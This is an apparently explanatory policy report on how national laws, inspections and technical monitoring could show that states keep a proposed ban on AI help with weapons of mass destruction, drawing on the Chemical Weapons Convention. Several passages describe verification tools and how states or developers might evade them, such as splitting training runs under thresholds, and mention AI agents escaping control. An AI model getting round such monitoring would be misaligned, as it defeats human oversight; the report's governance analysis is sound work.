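# National laws as evidence that states keep a ban on AI help with weapons

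## The proposed ban and the place of national law in it

An AI weapons-assistance ban is a proposed international rule that would forbid AI systems from giving people material help with weapons of mass destruction (biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological) or with serious cyberattacks. As of December 2026 no treaty contains such a rule. Scientists, former heads of government and some serving ministers have asked for one, or for something broad enough to include it. The idea is now common enough to raise the practical question of how anyone would know whether a country was keeping the ban.

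Checking whether states keep a ban on AI help with weapons would be harder than checking whether they keep most weapons agreements. Older treaties deal largely with things an inspector can count or sample, such as shells, chemical stocks and enriched uranium, and often with things a government owns. This ban would cover the answers a computer program gives to users' questions, and the program usually belongs to a private company. A government that joined would therefore be making a promise about other people's conduct. To keep that promise, it would have to pass laws, which it could then show to other governments as evidence of compliance. This report examines how strong that evidence would be.

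### What weapons assistance means

Most questions people ask AI systems about biology, chemistry or computer security are ordinary. No sensible version of the ban would stop an AI system from explaining to a student how a vaccine prepares the immune system to recognise a virus. The ban would exist to stop AI systems from giving people workable directions for turning a disease agent into a weapon. Many questions fall somewhere between, since a vaccine researcher and a poisoner can need some of the same laboratory knowledge, and deciding where a statute should draw the line is a separate drafting problem.

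The important measure is what specialists call uplift, the added ability a person gains from an AI system beyond what other available sources would give. A system that repeats a fact from an encyclopaedia gives almost none, however grim the fact. A system that works out why a beginner's attempt keeps failing and explains how to fix it may give a great deal, even if all of its advice is in print somewhere. Uplift also depends on who is asking, since a professor of virology has less to gain than a first-year student.

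Uplift is awkward for a treaty because nobody can establish it just by reading a model's answer. Somebody has to compare what people can do with the model and without it, then repeat the comparison when the next model comes out.

The closest thing to a draft text comes from the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a joint campaign by two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. The campaign defines a red line as a specific prohibition on an AI use or behaviour that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. One of its examples would prohibit deploying AI systems "that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction", and another the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can attack and disrupt critical infrastructure. The organisers offer these examples as illustrations without endorsing them, and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

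The weapons example forbids deployment, meaning putting a system into use. A company would therefore be in breach as soon as it released a model that would help with a weapon, even if nobody had yet asked it to, whereas a rule against dangerous answers would be broken only when the model gave one. "Facilitate" is also a very broad word that could cover ordinary chemistry tutoring. A workable treaty would need a narrower term, and the obvious candidate is some measure of uplift, meaning how much the model adds to a person's ability to make a weapon, which would require testing.

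### Why a treaty needs domestic law

A treaty is an agreement between states, so Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese AI laboratories cannot join one. If a government promises other governments that no AI system in its territory will help build a weapon, the promise alone does not give it the power to fine a company whose system does. In some countries, such as the Netherlands, courts can apply certain treaty provisions directly. Even there, a clause requiring the state to prohibit something does not establish whom prosecutors may charge, how heavy the penalty is or which office investigates.

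Implementing legislation, meaning the domestic laws by which a state carries out an international obligation, fills those gaps. For a weapons-assistance ban, a legislature would first have to describe the forbidden help in words that a court can apply, and then say who has the duty to prevent it. Current AI laws put most of their safety duties on frontier developers, the companies that train frontier models. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with very large computing power, and American laws mostly set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations.

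The computing threshold is convenient because scale is easy to state in a statute and gives some indication of how capable a model is likely to be. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) only calls the size of a training run "sometimes a proxy" for risk. A much smaller model built specially for biology could fall below the threshold and still be useful to a poisoner. A state might therefore have an excellent frontier AI law and still have a gap in its ban on AI help with weapons.

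Once the duty-holders are settled, the law would require them to take specific steps, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release and reporting the results and any serious incident. It would also set penalties, and it would need a regulator, a public office with the legal power to demand documents from companies, investigate incidents and punish breaches. The treaty binds the state, the statute binds the company, the regulator oversees the company, and the company has to make its model refuse to help with weapons. If a government signs the treaty but passes no statute, or passes the statute but gives the regulator no staff, the model may go on answering requests for that help.

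Companies already have internal rules on dangerous abilities, and the Global Call describes those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as early versions of red lines. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers also pledged to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. A legislature could borrow from these precedents, but a company can rewrite its own policy, thresholds differ between firms, and a foreign government has no standing to complain when a firm changes its rules. Domestic law would turn a company's policy into a legal obligation.

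The Global Call's enforcement plan has three parts, and national law is the second. The first is a treaty to harmonise the rules so that companies could not escape them by moving to a laxer country. National governments would then write the treaty into their own law, with regulators to license advanced systems and carry out mandatory safety audits, and with severe penalties for violations. Finally, an international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would independently check that systems from any company or country complied. If the treaty were adopted without that body, enforcement would depend much more on national law than the campaign plans.

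A second group of scientists, the signatories to the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, want developers to be required to demonstrate convincingly that no red line will be crossed, by rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. The statement comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western researchers. A state that wrote this requirement into law would have better evidence to show its treaty partners than a state whose prosecutors had to wait for a disaster. Companies would have to produce the evidence in order to do business, and the regulator would have it on file.

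### Where things stand in December 2026

The Global Call, launched on 22 September 2025 during the UN General Assembly session, asked governments to have an agreement on red lines in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The OECD counted over 200 prominent signatories at the launch, and the campaign now claims more than 300, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. The signatories include Ahmet Üzümcü, former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global chemical weapons ban.

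That will not happen. The campaign's more detailed timetable was less ambitious than its headline goal. By the end of the year, it hoped for either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers to launch them. Either would have started talks on a treaty, which states would still have had to draft, sign and put into national law.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the many proposals that have appeared since 2023, identifies where they agree and disagree, and recommends a conditional treaty. One binding treaty on AI exists, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no rule on weapons assistance. In a March 2026 report, the OPCW started listing ways people might misuse AI in connection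 with chemical weapons, which is early groundwork for a rule.

Official interest picked up in the last weeks of 2026. On 24 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). A week later, several EU ministers called for closer international cooperation, and Hungary's technology minister wanted the EU to initiate an international agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which relays reporting by Politico. Hungary had also proposed putting outside evaluators inside laboratories that develop advanced models. This proposal bears more directly on weapons assistance than the general appeals do, because evaluators could test what a model will help with before its public release.

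The United States and China matter most because most of the leading AI developers are there. Their governments discuss AI, including shared worries about bioweapons, hacking and AI agents that escape control. In September 2026 they agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Before the November meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

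The November meeting gave no reason to think Chan was wrong. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any form of "globalist" regulation of AI, while Xi asked for coordination to keep the technology under human control, as Veja reported in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. The agreement concerns how the two armies will behave, so it would not oblige either government to stop a commercial model from helping a stranger with a weapons project.

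The failed UN talks on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, concern a different subject but offer a useful comparison. More than 120 countries met in Geneva in November, and nearly 100 of them wanted binding rules quickly, but the meeting settled on two more years of work on proposals that may turn out to be optional. *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (Mother Jones, 2026) attributes this outcome to opposition from arms-producing states, including the United States, Israel and Russia, in a forum where every member has to agree.

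The failure over autonomous weapons does not by itself show that a ban on AI help with weapons would fail, because armies want those weapons, while presumably no government wants its citizens to get help with nerve agents. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation describes a more general difficulty to Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. Governments accept that AI carries risks but differ sharply on which ones, with a particular gap between the countries that lead the technology and developing countries. A ban on weapons help may be easier to agree on than most AI rules but still have to wait behind other priorities.

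### Laws, inspectors and instruments

If states agreed on the ban, each would want some assurance that the others were keeping it. Scher and Thiergart use the term "verification mechanisms" for any tool or procedure that makes one side more confident of the other's compliance, usually because it would reveal a breach. For a ban on AI help with weapons, a state could offer three broad kinds of evidence: its own laws, outside inspection and technical monitoring.

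To prove compliance through its laws, a state would hand over its implementing legislation, name the regulator, and provide the reports and records of penalties the system has produced. This would take little effort, and the state would decide what to hand over.

Under outside inspection, foreign or international staff might visit data centres, count chips, interview employees or run their own tests on a model. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors with enough physical access could often make up for technology that does not yet exist. They also rate whistleblower programmes and interviews highly, because these can check almost any sort of claim. But inspection is politically difficult. *Treaty-Following AI*, a study of how AI agents might themselves keep to treaties, lists intrusive monitoring among the main hurdles that advanced AI agreements would face, and a country that regards its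 AI industry as a strategic asset won't easily let a rival's engineers inspect it. Someone would also have to employ the inspectors. A post on the legal blog Völkerrechtsblog starts from China's July 2025 proposal for an international AI organisation and argues for a treaty-based body with authority to monitor compliance.

Technical monitoring would use hardware and software to check compliance. Much of the research focuses on detecting whether a country is secretly training a very large model, and the proposed tools suit that purpose, such as chips that report their own location or limits on how much data can flow between groups of chips. These tools are less suited to detecting weapons assistance, because a state could declare every chip it owns and still host a model that gives dangerous answers.

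Scher and Thiergart's discussion of how one country might check another's tests of an AI model is more useful here. The checker has to know that the model under test is the one the public uses, both sides have to be able to protect their secrets, and the test has to measure what it is meant to measure. A sealed area inside a chip that runs only code both sides have approved could help confirm the model's identity and protect secrets. But existing chips may not withstand attack by a determined government, and the science of testing was at an early stage when Scher and Thiergart wrote. The other route is to monitor every copy of the model wherever it runs, which is very hard and looks close to impossible for a model whose files anyone can download.

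They concluded in November 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they examined needed years of research before use, though they thought many agreements could still be verified if governments wanted it enough. Some of those tools have probably advanced in the two years since. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are confident that constraints on how companies develop and release frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited. But auditors need permission to enter a company's premises, and so far that permission comes either from the company or from national law.

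Domestic law is the only kind of proof that states could start assembling now, and this report compares it with inspection and monitoring. These kinds of proof overlap, since a national regulator could run the same tests as a foreign inspector, and many of Scher and Thiergart's mechanisms would work for domestic rules as well as international ones. How much domestic law proves depends largely on whom the other governments distrust. If they fear a careless company, a good statute and an active regulator are serious evidence. Scher and Thiergart had a harder case in mind, in which a well-resourced state cheats on purpose, so the suspected state itself writes the statute and appoints the regulator.

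## What a national law can and cannot prove

A government that offered its own laws as proof of compliance would be asking its treaty partners to accept six claims together:

1. The state has a law against AI help with weapons.
2. The law covers the conduct that the treaty forbids.
3. The law binds everyone who is able to commit that conduct.
4. A regulator can see breaches.
5. Courts or regulators punish the breaches they find.
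6. The state reports all of this truthfully.

If all six claims are true, the state is very probably keeping the ban. Foreign lawyers can check a statute's wording from abroad, but the claims about enforcement and honesty depend on facts inside the country, and most of the people who know those facts work for the government or for the companies it regulates. How much this matters depends on whether the state promised to pass a law, to take reasonable care, or to guarantee that nobody gives the help at all.

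### Three promises a treaty could contain

A duty to legislate would require each state to pass laws against AI help with weapons. The statute would then be almost the whole proof of compliance, since passing it is what the state promised. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, quotes a 1926 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice that treats a country's laws as acts of the state, like its administrative measures. A treaty partner would need to confirm only that the law is in force and covers everything required. However, a state could meet this duty in full while a company in the country still provided AI help with nerve agents.

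Under a duty of reasonable care, which lawyers call due diligence, the state would have to do what one can fairly expect of a competent government to stop companies and individuals from giving such help. The International Court of Justice explained in its 2010 Pulp Mills judgment, on a river dispute between Argentina and Uruguay, that due diligence requires appropriate rules and some vigilance in enforcing them, including against private operators. The statute is therefore a necessary part of the proof, but a partner would also want to see inspections, staff and penalties. A terrible incident would not by itself show that a state with all of these had broken its promise, though a state whose regulator did nothing to enforce the same statute would find it hard to defend itself.

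Under a duty of result, the state would promise that no AI system in its jurisdiction ever gives material help with a weapon. A statute proves little about compliance with this duty, because one confirmed case would put the state in breach, however good its law, and a country with no AI developers and no AI law might comply perfectly. The weapons example in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* reads most like this duty. Governments would probably resist it, since they cannot control a model that anyone can download. They seem more likely to accept a duty of due diligence, and the six claims matter most under that duty.

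### When a company's act counts as the state's

The International Law Commission also wrote the ordinary rules on when a state answers for conduct, and the UN General Assembly took note of them in December 2001. A state answers for the conduct of its organs, including its legislature, ministries, courts, police and regional authorities. It does not normally answer for private people or companies, because the commission wanted to limit responsibility to conduct that involves the state as an organisation and to recognise that private persons act on their own account.

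If a company's AI model gives a stranger instructions for turning a bacterium into a weapon, that is the company's act, not the government's. The government would still be responsible for its own failures, such as ignoring a warning or passing no law where the treaty required one, because the rules on state responsibility treat a state organ's omissions the same way as its acts.

A company's conduct does count as the state's when the law gives the company public powers and it is using them. The commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers, whose policing counts as an act of the state but whose ticket sales do not. By the same reasoning, if a legislature let a private auditor license AI models, the auditor's licensing decisions would probably count as acts of the state, but its consultancy work would not.

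Private conduct also counts as the state's when the state instructs, directs or controls it, and the standard for control is high. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice considered whether the United States was responsible for abuses by the contras, a rebel force it funded and supported. The Court held that heavy subsidies and even general control were not enough, and that Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had effective control of the particular operations in which the abuses took place. A war crimes tribunal later used a looser test, "overall control", for armed groups in the former Yugoslavia, but the International Law Commission noted that the tribunal was answering a different legal question. Under the Nicaragua standard, a government grant or cheap electricity would not make a laboratory's conduct an act of the state, but a ministry's order to remove a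 model's safeguards would make the removal one.

State ownership of a company is not enough to make the state responsible for what the company does. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal declined to blame Iran when a state-owned oil company seized property, because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to direct the seizure. The tribunal did hold the state responsible where a government used its stake to bring about a particular result. A partner who suspected a state-owned AI company would therefore need evidence of what officials told the company to do.

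Without a clause about private conduct, states would almost never breach a weapons-assistance ban, because nearly all the conduct in question is that of companies and their users. The commission's rules allow a treaty to go further through a "specific undertaking or guarantee", such as a duty of result. Under the same rules, a state cannot plead its own internal law as a defence, and it is responsible for officials who exceed their authority while acting in their official capacity.

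### Objections to the six claims

A legislature can easily pass a law to please its treaty partners and then give it no money or staff. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) covers certificates for AI systems and the people and organisations behind them, but it describes a common failure that also applies to statutes, which can be adopted as symbols and never put into practice. Still, a statute does more than a certificate. It gives prosecutors a charge to bring and courts a rule to apply, even after the ministers who sponsored it lose interest. Repealing it is a public act that partners would notice.

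A law can match the treaty's wording without addressing the danger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that even if a checker could prove that a model stayed under a computing limit, or scored below some level on a risk test, somebody would still have to show that the limit or score addresses the underlying worry. Numerical rules also become outdated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the computing power used to train leading systems has doubled about every six months, while a threshold in a statute stays the same until a government changes it. But gaps in a law's text are the easiest defects to find, because any foreign ministry or university can read it. If states regularly reviewed each other's laws, they would deal with most of this problem.

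The claim that the law binds everyone is weaker, because AI laws often exempt the armed forces and intelligence agencies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers only civilian rules because governments often do not publish their rules for military AI, so an outsider cannot tell a secret rule from no rule at all. A statute that exempts a military laboratory gives the treaty partners no evidence about what the laboratory is doing. The state's defenders can reply that no statute is necessary, because the laboratory is an organ of the state and the treaty binds it directly, but that only settles who would be responsible for a breach.

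Regulators, for their part, may know only what companies choose to tell them. When Ansari compared the approaches of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom, all three relied on computing figures that developers report themselves. None had an independent technical way to check that the figures were accurate, that companies had disclosed every relevant training run, or that nobody had slipped under a threshold by splitting a run into parts. (The American rules in this comparison came from a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.)

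A national regulator has advantages over a foreign inspector. It can question staff under threat of penalty, and look at a company's secrets without handing them to a rival power. Cloud providers already record chip-hours, power draw and network traffic for billing and other business purposes. Software that analyses such data has distinguished AI training from other computing work with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, though Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate evasion. Even if the software were perfect, the regulator would still have to test the model or see records of how people used it to find out whether it helps with weapons.

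Governments may also be reluctant to punish their own leading companies. Baker and colleagues observed American and Chinese lawmakers backing away from stricter proposals in 2025 because each side feared falling behind the other. A lack of penalties is hard to interpret, since it can mean that companies behave well or that nobody is checking. But a working regulator builds up other records long before its first big fine, such as records of information requests, orders to repair a safeguard and follow-up visits. A state could show these to its partners without waiting for a disaster, and a regulator that had none after several years would deserve suspicion.

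The hardest claim to support is that a government is reporting honestly, because the government that wants to be believed also writes the report. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) cites a remark by Hans Blix when he ran the International Atomic Energy Agency. He compared its inspections to those of a lift company, and observed that a sign saying the building's owner had inspected the lift might not be as credible. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after it had joined the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Independent courts and newspapers give some protection against false reports about company regulation, because many people would have to stay silent, including judges, opposition politicians and the companies' own lawyers. That protection is much weaker where one party controls the courts and the press, and it is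 weak everywhere for military secrets.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A national law is weak evidence of compliance if states that break the ban pass laws almost as often as states that keep it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 states have joined the ban, and that 700 keep it and 300 do not. An observer who knows nothing else about a state should be 70% confident that it complies. Every member is under pressure to pass a law, so suppose that 95% of the compliant states do so, and 80% of the others. Then 665 compliant states and 240 non-compliant ones have a law, so about 73% of the states with a law comply. Seeing the law therefore raises the observer's confidence by less than four percentage points.

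The absence of a law would matter far more. Of the 95 states without one, only 35 comply, so confidence that a state without a law is complying would fall to about 37%. With these numbers, partners should expect a law before they take a state's commitment seriously, but should rely on other evidence to prove that it complies.

Suppose the observer looks instead for an enforcement record, which 50% of compliant states have but only 10% of non-compliant states do. Then 350 compliant and 30 non-compliant states have a record, so finding one raises confidence from 70% to about 92%. Finding none lowers it to about 56%, because 350 compliant and 270 non-compliant states have no record. An observer who had already counted the law and started from 73% would end at about 93% or 61%, if the same enforcement rates hold among states that have passed a law.

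An enforcement record is stronger evidence than a law because compliant states are five times as likely as non-compliant states to have an enforcement record, but only about 1.2 times as likely to have a law. That advantage shrinks if non-compliant states can imitate compliance. If 40% of them could stage a few prosecutions, an enforcement record would raise confidence from 70% to only about 74%. Under a new treaty, hardly any state would have had time to build a record, so the lack of one would be weak evidence of non-compliance. If only 5% of compliant states and 1% of non-compliant states had a record, its absence would lower confidence from 70% to about 69%.

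The conclusion also depends on how much the observer trusted the state to begin with. A rival government that started out 20% confident that the state keeps the ban would be only about 23% confident after seeing the law, and about 56% confident after seeing the enforcement record that satisfied the friendlier observer.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues think international oversight could rely largely on domestic rules if an outside body assessed them. They propose an International AI Organisation that would certify jurisdictions rather than firms or individual AI projects. To earn a certificate, a state would have to write the international standards into its own law and show that it could reliably enforce them. Trager, Kreps and Harack explain in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a state could fail because its rules were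 too lax or because it did not apply them. Under the standards the report sketches, national regulators would license the largest models, the firms that train them and the big data centres, and firms would have to submit details of a new model before building it.

The proposal copies existing bodies that work this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country supervises its airlines, and the US aviation regulator can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, checks whether a country's laws exist and assesses 11 outcomes to see whether they work. Under the proposal, certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states advanced chips.

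Trager and colleagues would consider making these trade bans a condition of certification. Punishing a state that breaks the rules usually takes political effort, so governments leave it to one another. If the punishment were already in each state's law, a government would have to make an effort to avoid it. Trager and colleagues concede that the arrangement could collapse if a few large markets left.

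The proposal would certify countries partly to protect firms' secrets. International staff who examined the most advanced firms closely enough to judge their safety would learn how the firms build their systems, and that knowledge could leak. The home regulator would examine the firms instead. Smaller states could ask the international organisation to monitor their firms, which would answer Blix's complaint about the owner inspecting his own lift.

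Certification would make a law much better evidence, because a cheating state would have to pass a statute and also deceive an experienced examiner. But in the countries with leading laboratories, where a breach would be most dangerous, the examiner would mostly inspect the regulator, not the firms. The plan also excludes AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues expected the serious risks to appear in the civilian sector first, and thought military agreements would take longer. The trade penalty would probably deter a small importer of AI more than a country that makes the systems others want to buy.

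### Evidence that does not rest on trust

Like Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues look for methods that would work even against states determined to hide what they are doing. One of their example rules is close to a ban on AI help with weapons. It would require developers to test future frontier models for how much they increase access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before large-scale release.

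A state's partners would have to check the models it declares and confirm that it has no undeclared ones in known or hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate sources of evidence: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Any one of these, fully developed, could verify compliance alone, and a cheating state would have to defeat every one in use.

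Baker and colleagues expect, though, that states could get round the chip-based and device-based methods until researchers make substantial progress. Ansari, who rated 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness, found that those most needed for checking a treaty were also the least mature. Ansari cites one estimate that the chip-based mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that getting enough of the new chips into use would take four more years. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

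The hardware monitoring methods that Baker and colleagues describe cover only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so they would miss a small biology model or a downloaded copy. Prosecutors could still use a national criminal law against the person who supplied the model, if investigators found out. Domestic law can therefore help in cases that hardware monitoring misses, though it is much weaker evidence against a government that cheats on purpose.

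Some provisions of domestic law would also help with that harder case. An employee who knows that a state laboratory is breaking the ban needs a way to report it outside the government and protection afterwards. Baker and colleagues treat state suppression of whistleblowers as a problem that any such programme has to solve. A state could give AI workers a legal right to report directly to an international body. That right would be stronger evidence for treaty partners than most of the statute, since a government that planned to cheat would be unlikely to grant it.

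## The Chemical Weapons Convention: national laws alongside inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention has relied on both national laws and foreign inspectors since it came into force in 1997, so its record gives some idea of how much each contributes. Its 193 members have promised never to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Like the proposed ban on AI help with weapons, the convention also covers assistance. Article I forbids a member to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention prohibits, according to the text published by NACWC, India's office for the convention. Article VII requires each member to impose the same prohibitions on people and companies under its jurisdiction.

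### What Article VII requires

Article VII, as the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces it, requires members to adopt "the necessary measures". In particular, they must prohibit people and companies on their territory, or anywhere else under their jurisdiction, from doing anything the convention forbids a state to do. They must do this partly through criminal law, so a voluntary code or a licensing scheme would not be enough by itself.

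A member must also not permit forbidden activity in any place under its control, even outside its own territory. If its army occupies part of a neighbouring country, for example, the member must stop chemical weapons work there even if its own laws do not apply.

The next clause requires each member to extend its criminal law to its nationals abroad. A chemist who takes a job making nerve agent in another country would then be committing a crime at home as well. The clause covers only natural persons, meaning human beings, so it does not oblige a member to punish its companies for what they do overseas. The same wording in an AI treaty would leave a large gap, because a company can serve users worldwide from servers in another country.

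Article VII also requires members to give each other legal assistance, which matters when the suspect is in one country and the evidence in another. Each member must name a National Authority, the office that runs national implementation and deals with the OPCW, and must tell the OPCW what legislative and administrative measures it has taken. According to OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), all 193 members except Somalia had a National Authority by 31 July 2025. By then 184 had reported on their laws at least once, and 159 had sent the text of some or all of them. Article VII does not require members to report prosecutions, staff numbers or budgets.

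### The initial measures

In 2013 the members agreed on new criteria for judging each other's laws, because they considered the old ones obsolete and ineffective. The new "initial measures" are the minimum for a state that has no chemical weapons and no factory it must declare:

- definitions of the convention's main terms;
- controls on toxic chemicals, including reports on imports and exports of the chemicals on the convention's lists;
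- a ban on the activities that the convention prohibits;
- penalties for breaking the law;
- criminal law that applies to nationals abroad;
- a legal basis for more detailed regulations;
- a National Authority.

The convention sorts chemicals by danger and usefulness into lists called schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses, while industry often makes the chemicals in Schedule 3 in large quantities. A country with a chemical industry needs additional laws that make companies supply data about these chemicals and let inspectors into factories, and that protect trade secrets. The OPCW counts 126 members with at least one of these additional measures.

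National law was a weak part of the convention in its early years. In October 2003 about 60% of members had reported on their laws, and about a third said their laws covered all the key areas, according to *Capacity Building to Prevent and Respond to Chemical Terrorism* (2025), an article on a blog about chemical warfare. The members responded that month with the OPCW's *Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII Obligations* (2003). The UN Security Council's Resolution 1540 then required every state to have weapons laws, and the convention's members adopted a follow-up decision to their plan in 2005.

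The counts since 2013 all use the initial measures. The figures for 2020 come from OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2020), and the others from the 2025 edition.

| Date | Members with implementing legislation | Members whose legislation covers all initial measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 142 | 107 |
| July 2020 | 158 | 119 |
| July 2024 | 164 | 128 |
| July 2025 | 166 | 130 |

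Over 12 years, 23 more members reached the minimum. At that pace the remaining 63 would need more than 30 years. In *Promoting national implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Walsh, Renaudin and colleagues (2025) welcomed the latest increase but pointed out that it was only two states in a year.

More members have made chemical weapons a crime than have adopted all the initial measures. The OPCW reports that 153 members fully prohibit chemical weapons in domestic law and 150 have penalties for breaking the prohibition. Adoption of the full set varies by region, with all 23 members in Eastern Europe having every initial measure, compared with 25 of the 52 in Africa.

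Most of the 27 members with no reported legislation are small or poor countries, such as Tonga, Malawi and Haiti. The OPCW attributes the delays to other priorities, a shortage of people who can draft the law, and elections that bring in ministers who have to learn the subject. A missing law is therefore weak evidence that a country wants chemical weapons. Under an AI treaty, dozens of countries with no AI industry would probably also take decades to pass a law.

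### How the OPCW arrives at its figures

Each year the OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, ask every member to fill in a table about its laws. In 2025, 136 members replied. When a member does not reply, the staff generally leave its previous grade unchanged. Comoros, Kiribati, Lesotho and Niue last sent updates between 2010 and 2012, before the current criteria existed, yet all four are among the 130 members with full marks.

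Members report their own grades, but the staff question them. In 2025 some members described less complete laws than they had claimed before, and several amended their answers after the OPCW contacted them. An online platform, introduced in 2020, makes such inconsistencies easier to spot. The number of members with legislation fell from 160 in 2019 to 158 in 2020, a year in which the staff made corrections after legal reviews. Many of the errors seem to come from poor record-keeping. Some governments have told the OPCW that they have no full overview of their own laws on the subject, and ministries do not always tell the National Authority when a law changes.

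The staff also read legislation, but in detail only when a member asks. They reviewed texts from six members in the year to July 2025. This check is better than a questionnaire, and an AI treaty could include it cheaply, since a few good lawyers could read every AI statute in the world.

But even a careful reading covers only the text of a law. In the OPCW (2021) table, an "X" for trade in listed chemicals means that the national law lets the government collect the information it must report and sets a penalty for anyone who fails to supply it. A government can get an X without ever having applied the penalty. An X also does not show how judges will interpret the law. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that the American implementing statute did not cover an amateur poisoning.

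The checklist also omits measures that a serious government would want. Walsh and colleagues recommend that members add export controls, chemical security rules and oversight of research that could have both peaceful and military uses. AI help with chemistry would fall closest to research oversight, which is not part of the minimum checklist.

National laws can also lag behind changes to the treaty. In June 2020, new entries in Schedule 1 took effect, covering the Novichok nerve agents among others. Five years later, the OPCW had information that 82 members had put the changes into effect in domestic law, either by amendment or automatically. Another 12 were working on it. The remaining 99 had made no change or had not told the OPCW of one. If a treaty's list of dangerous AI capabilities changed every year, national laws would fall behind much faster, unless they referred directly to the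 international list.

### The British system at work

The UK implements the Convention through its Chemical Weapons Act 1996, which requires the government to report to Parliament every year on how the Act is working. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), the UK's National Authority, an office in the department, collected information from about 350 organisations in 2025.

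The work starts with declarations, which the Act requires from companies, universities and individuals who handle certain chemicals. They must tell the Authority what they make, use, import and export. The Authority combines the declarations and sends them to the OPCW, which requires them within 90 days of the end of the year they cover. In 2025 the Authority sent them on 18 March. That year 66 organisations declared large-scale production of organic chemicals, nine declared work with Schedule 2 chemicals above the threshold, and 253 supplied data on smaller quantities.

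OPCW inspectors then visit some of the declared sites to check that the declarations are accurate. They made five visits in the UK in 2025. Three were to chemical producers, and at one they took and analysed samples. The other two were to the defence laboratory at Porton Down, which houses the country's small Schedule 1 facility and a store where it destroys old chemical weapons. All five visits ended with no unresolved issues. The OPCW has made 227 inspections in the UK since 1997.

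The Act also requires a licence for work with Schedule 1 chemicals. Eleven organisations held one in 2025 for pharmaceutical, medical or research purposes, and two of them were allowed to produce the chemicals. Licence holders must report each year what they made and used, which helps the government keep the national total under the convention's limit of one tonne.

The inspectors depend on national law, because only the Act requires private companies to let them in. Inspections also make the law more credible, because foreign governments do not have to rely on the Authority's account of what happens at a declared factory.

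The report does not cover prosecutions or how the Authority finds organisations that should have made a declaration but have not. Its inspection results apply only to declared sites.

### Syria

Syria joined the convention in October 2013 and declared a stockpile, and by the following year the OPCW had verified its destruction. Bashar al-Assad's government continued to use chemical weapons, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* recounts. In April 2020 an OPCW team set up to identify those responsible for chemical attacks found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out three in the town of Al-Lataminah in March 2017, using sarin, a nerve agent, in two of them and dropping chlorine on a hospital in the third.

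Abdulghany (2026) writes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition* that Assad's government denied using chemical weapons, concealed information and obstructed the investigators. He directs a Syrian human rights group that has long opposed Assad. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare what remained of its programme and correct its original declaration. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its right to vote and hold office in the OPCW, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported. No member had received that penalty before.

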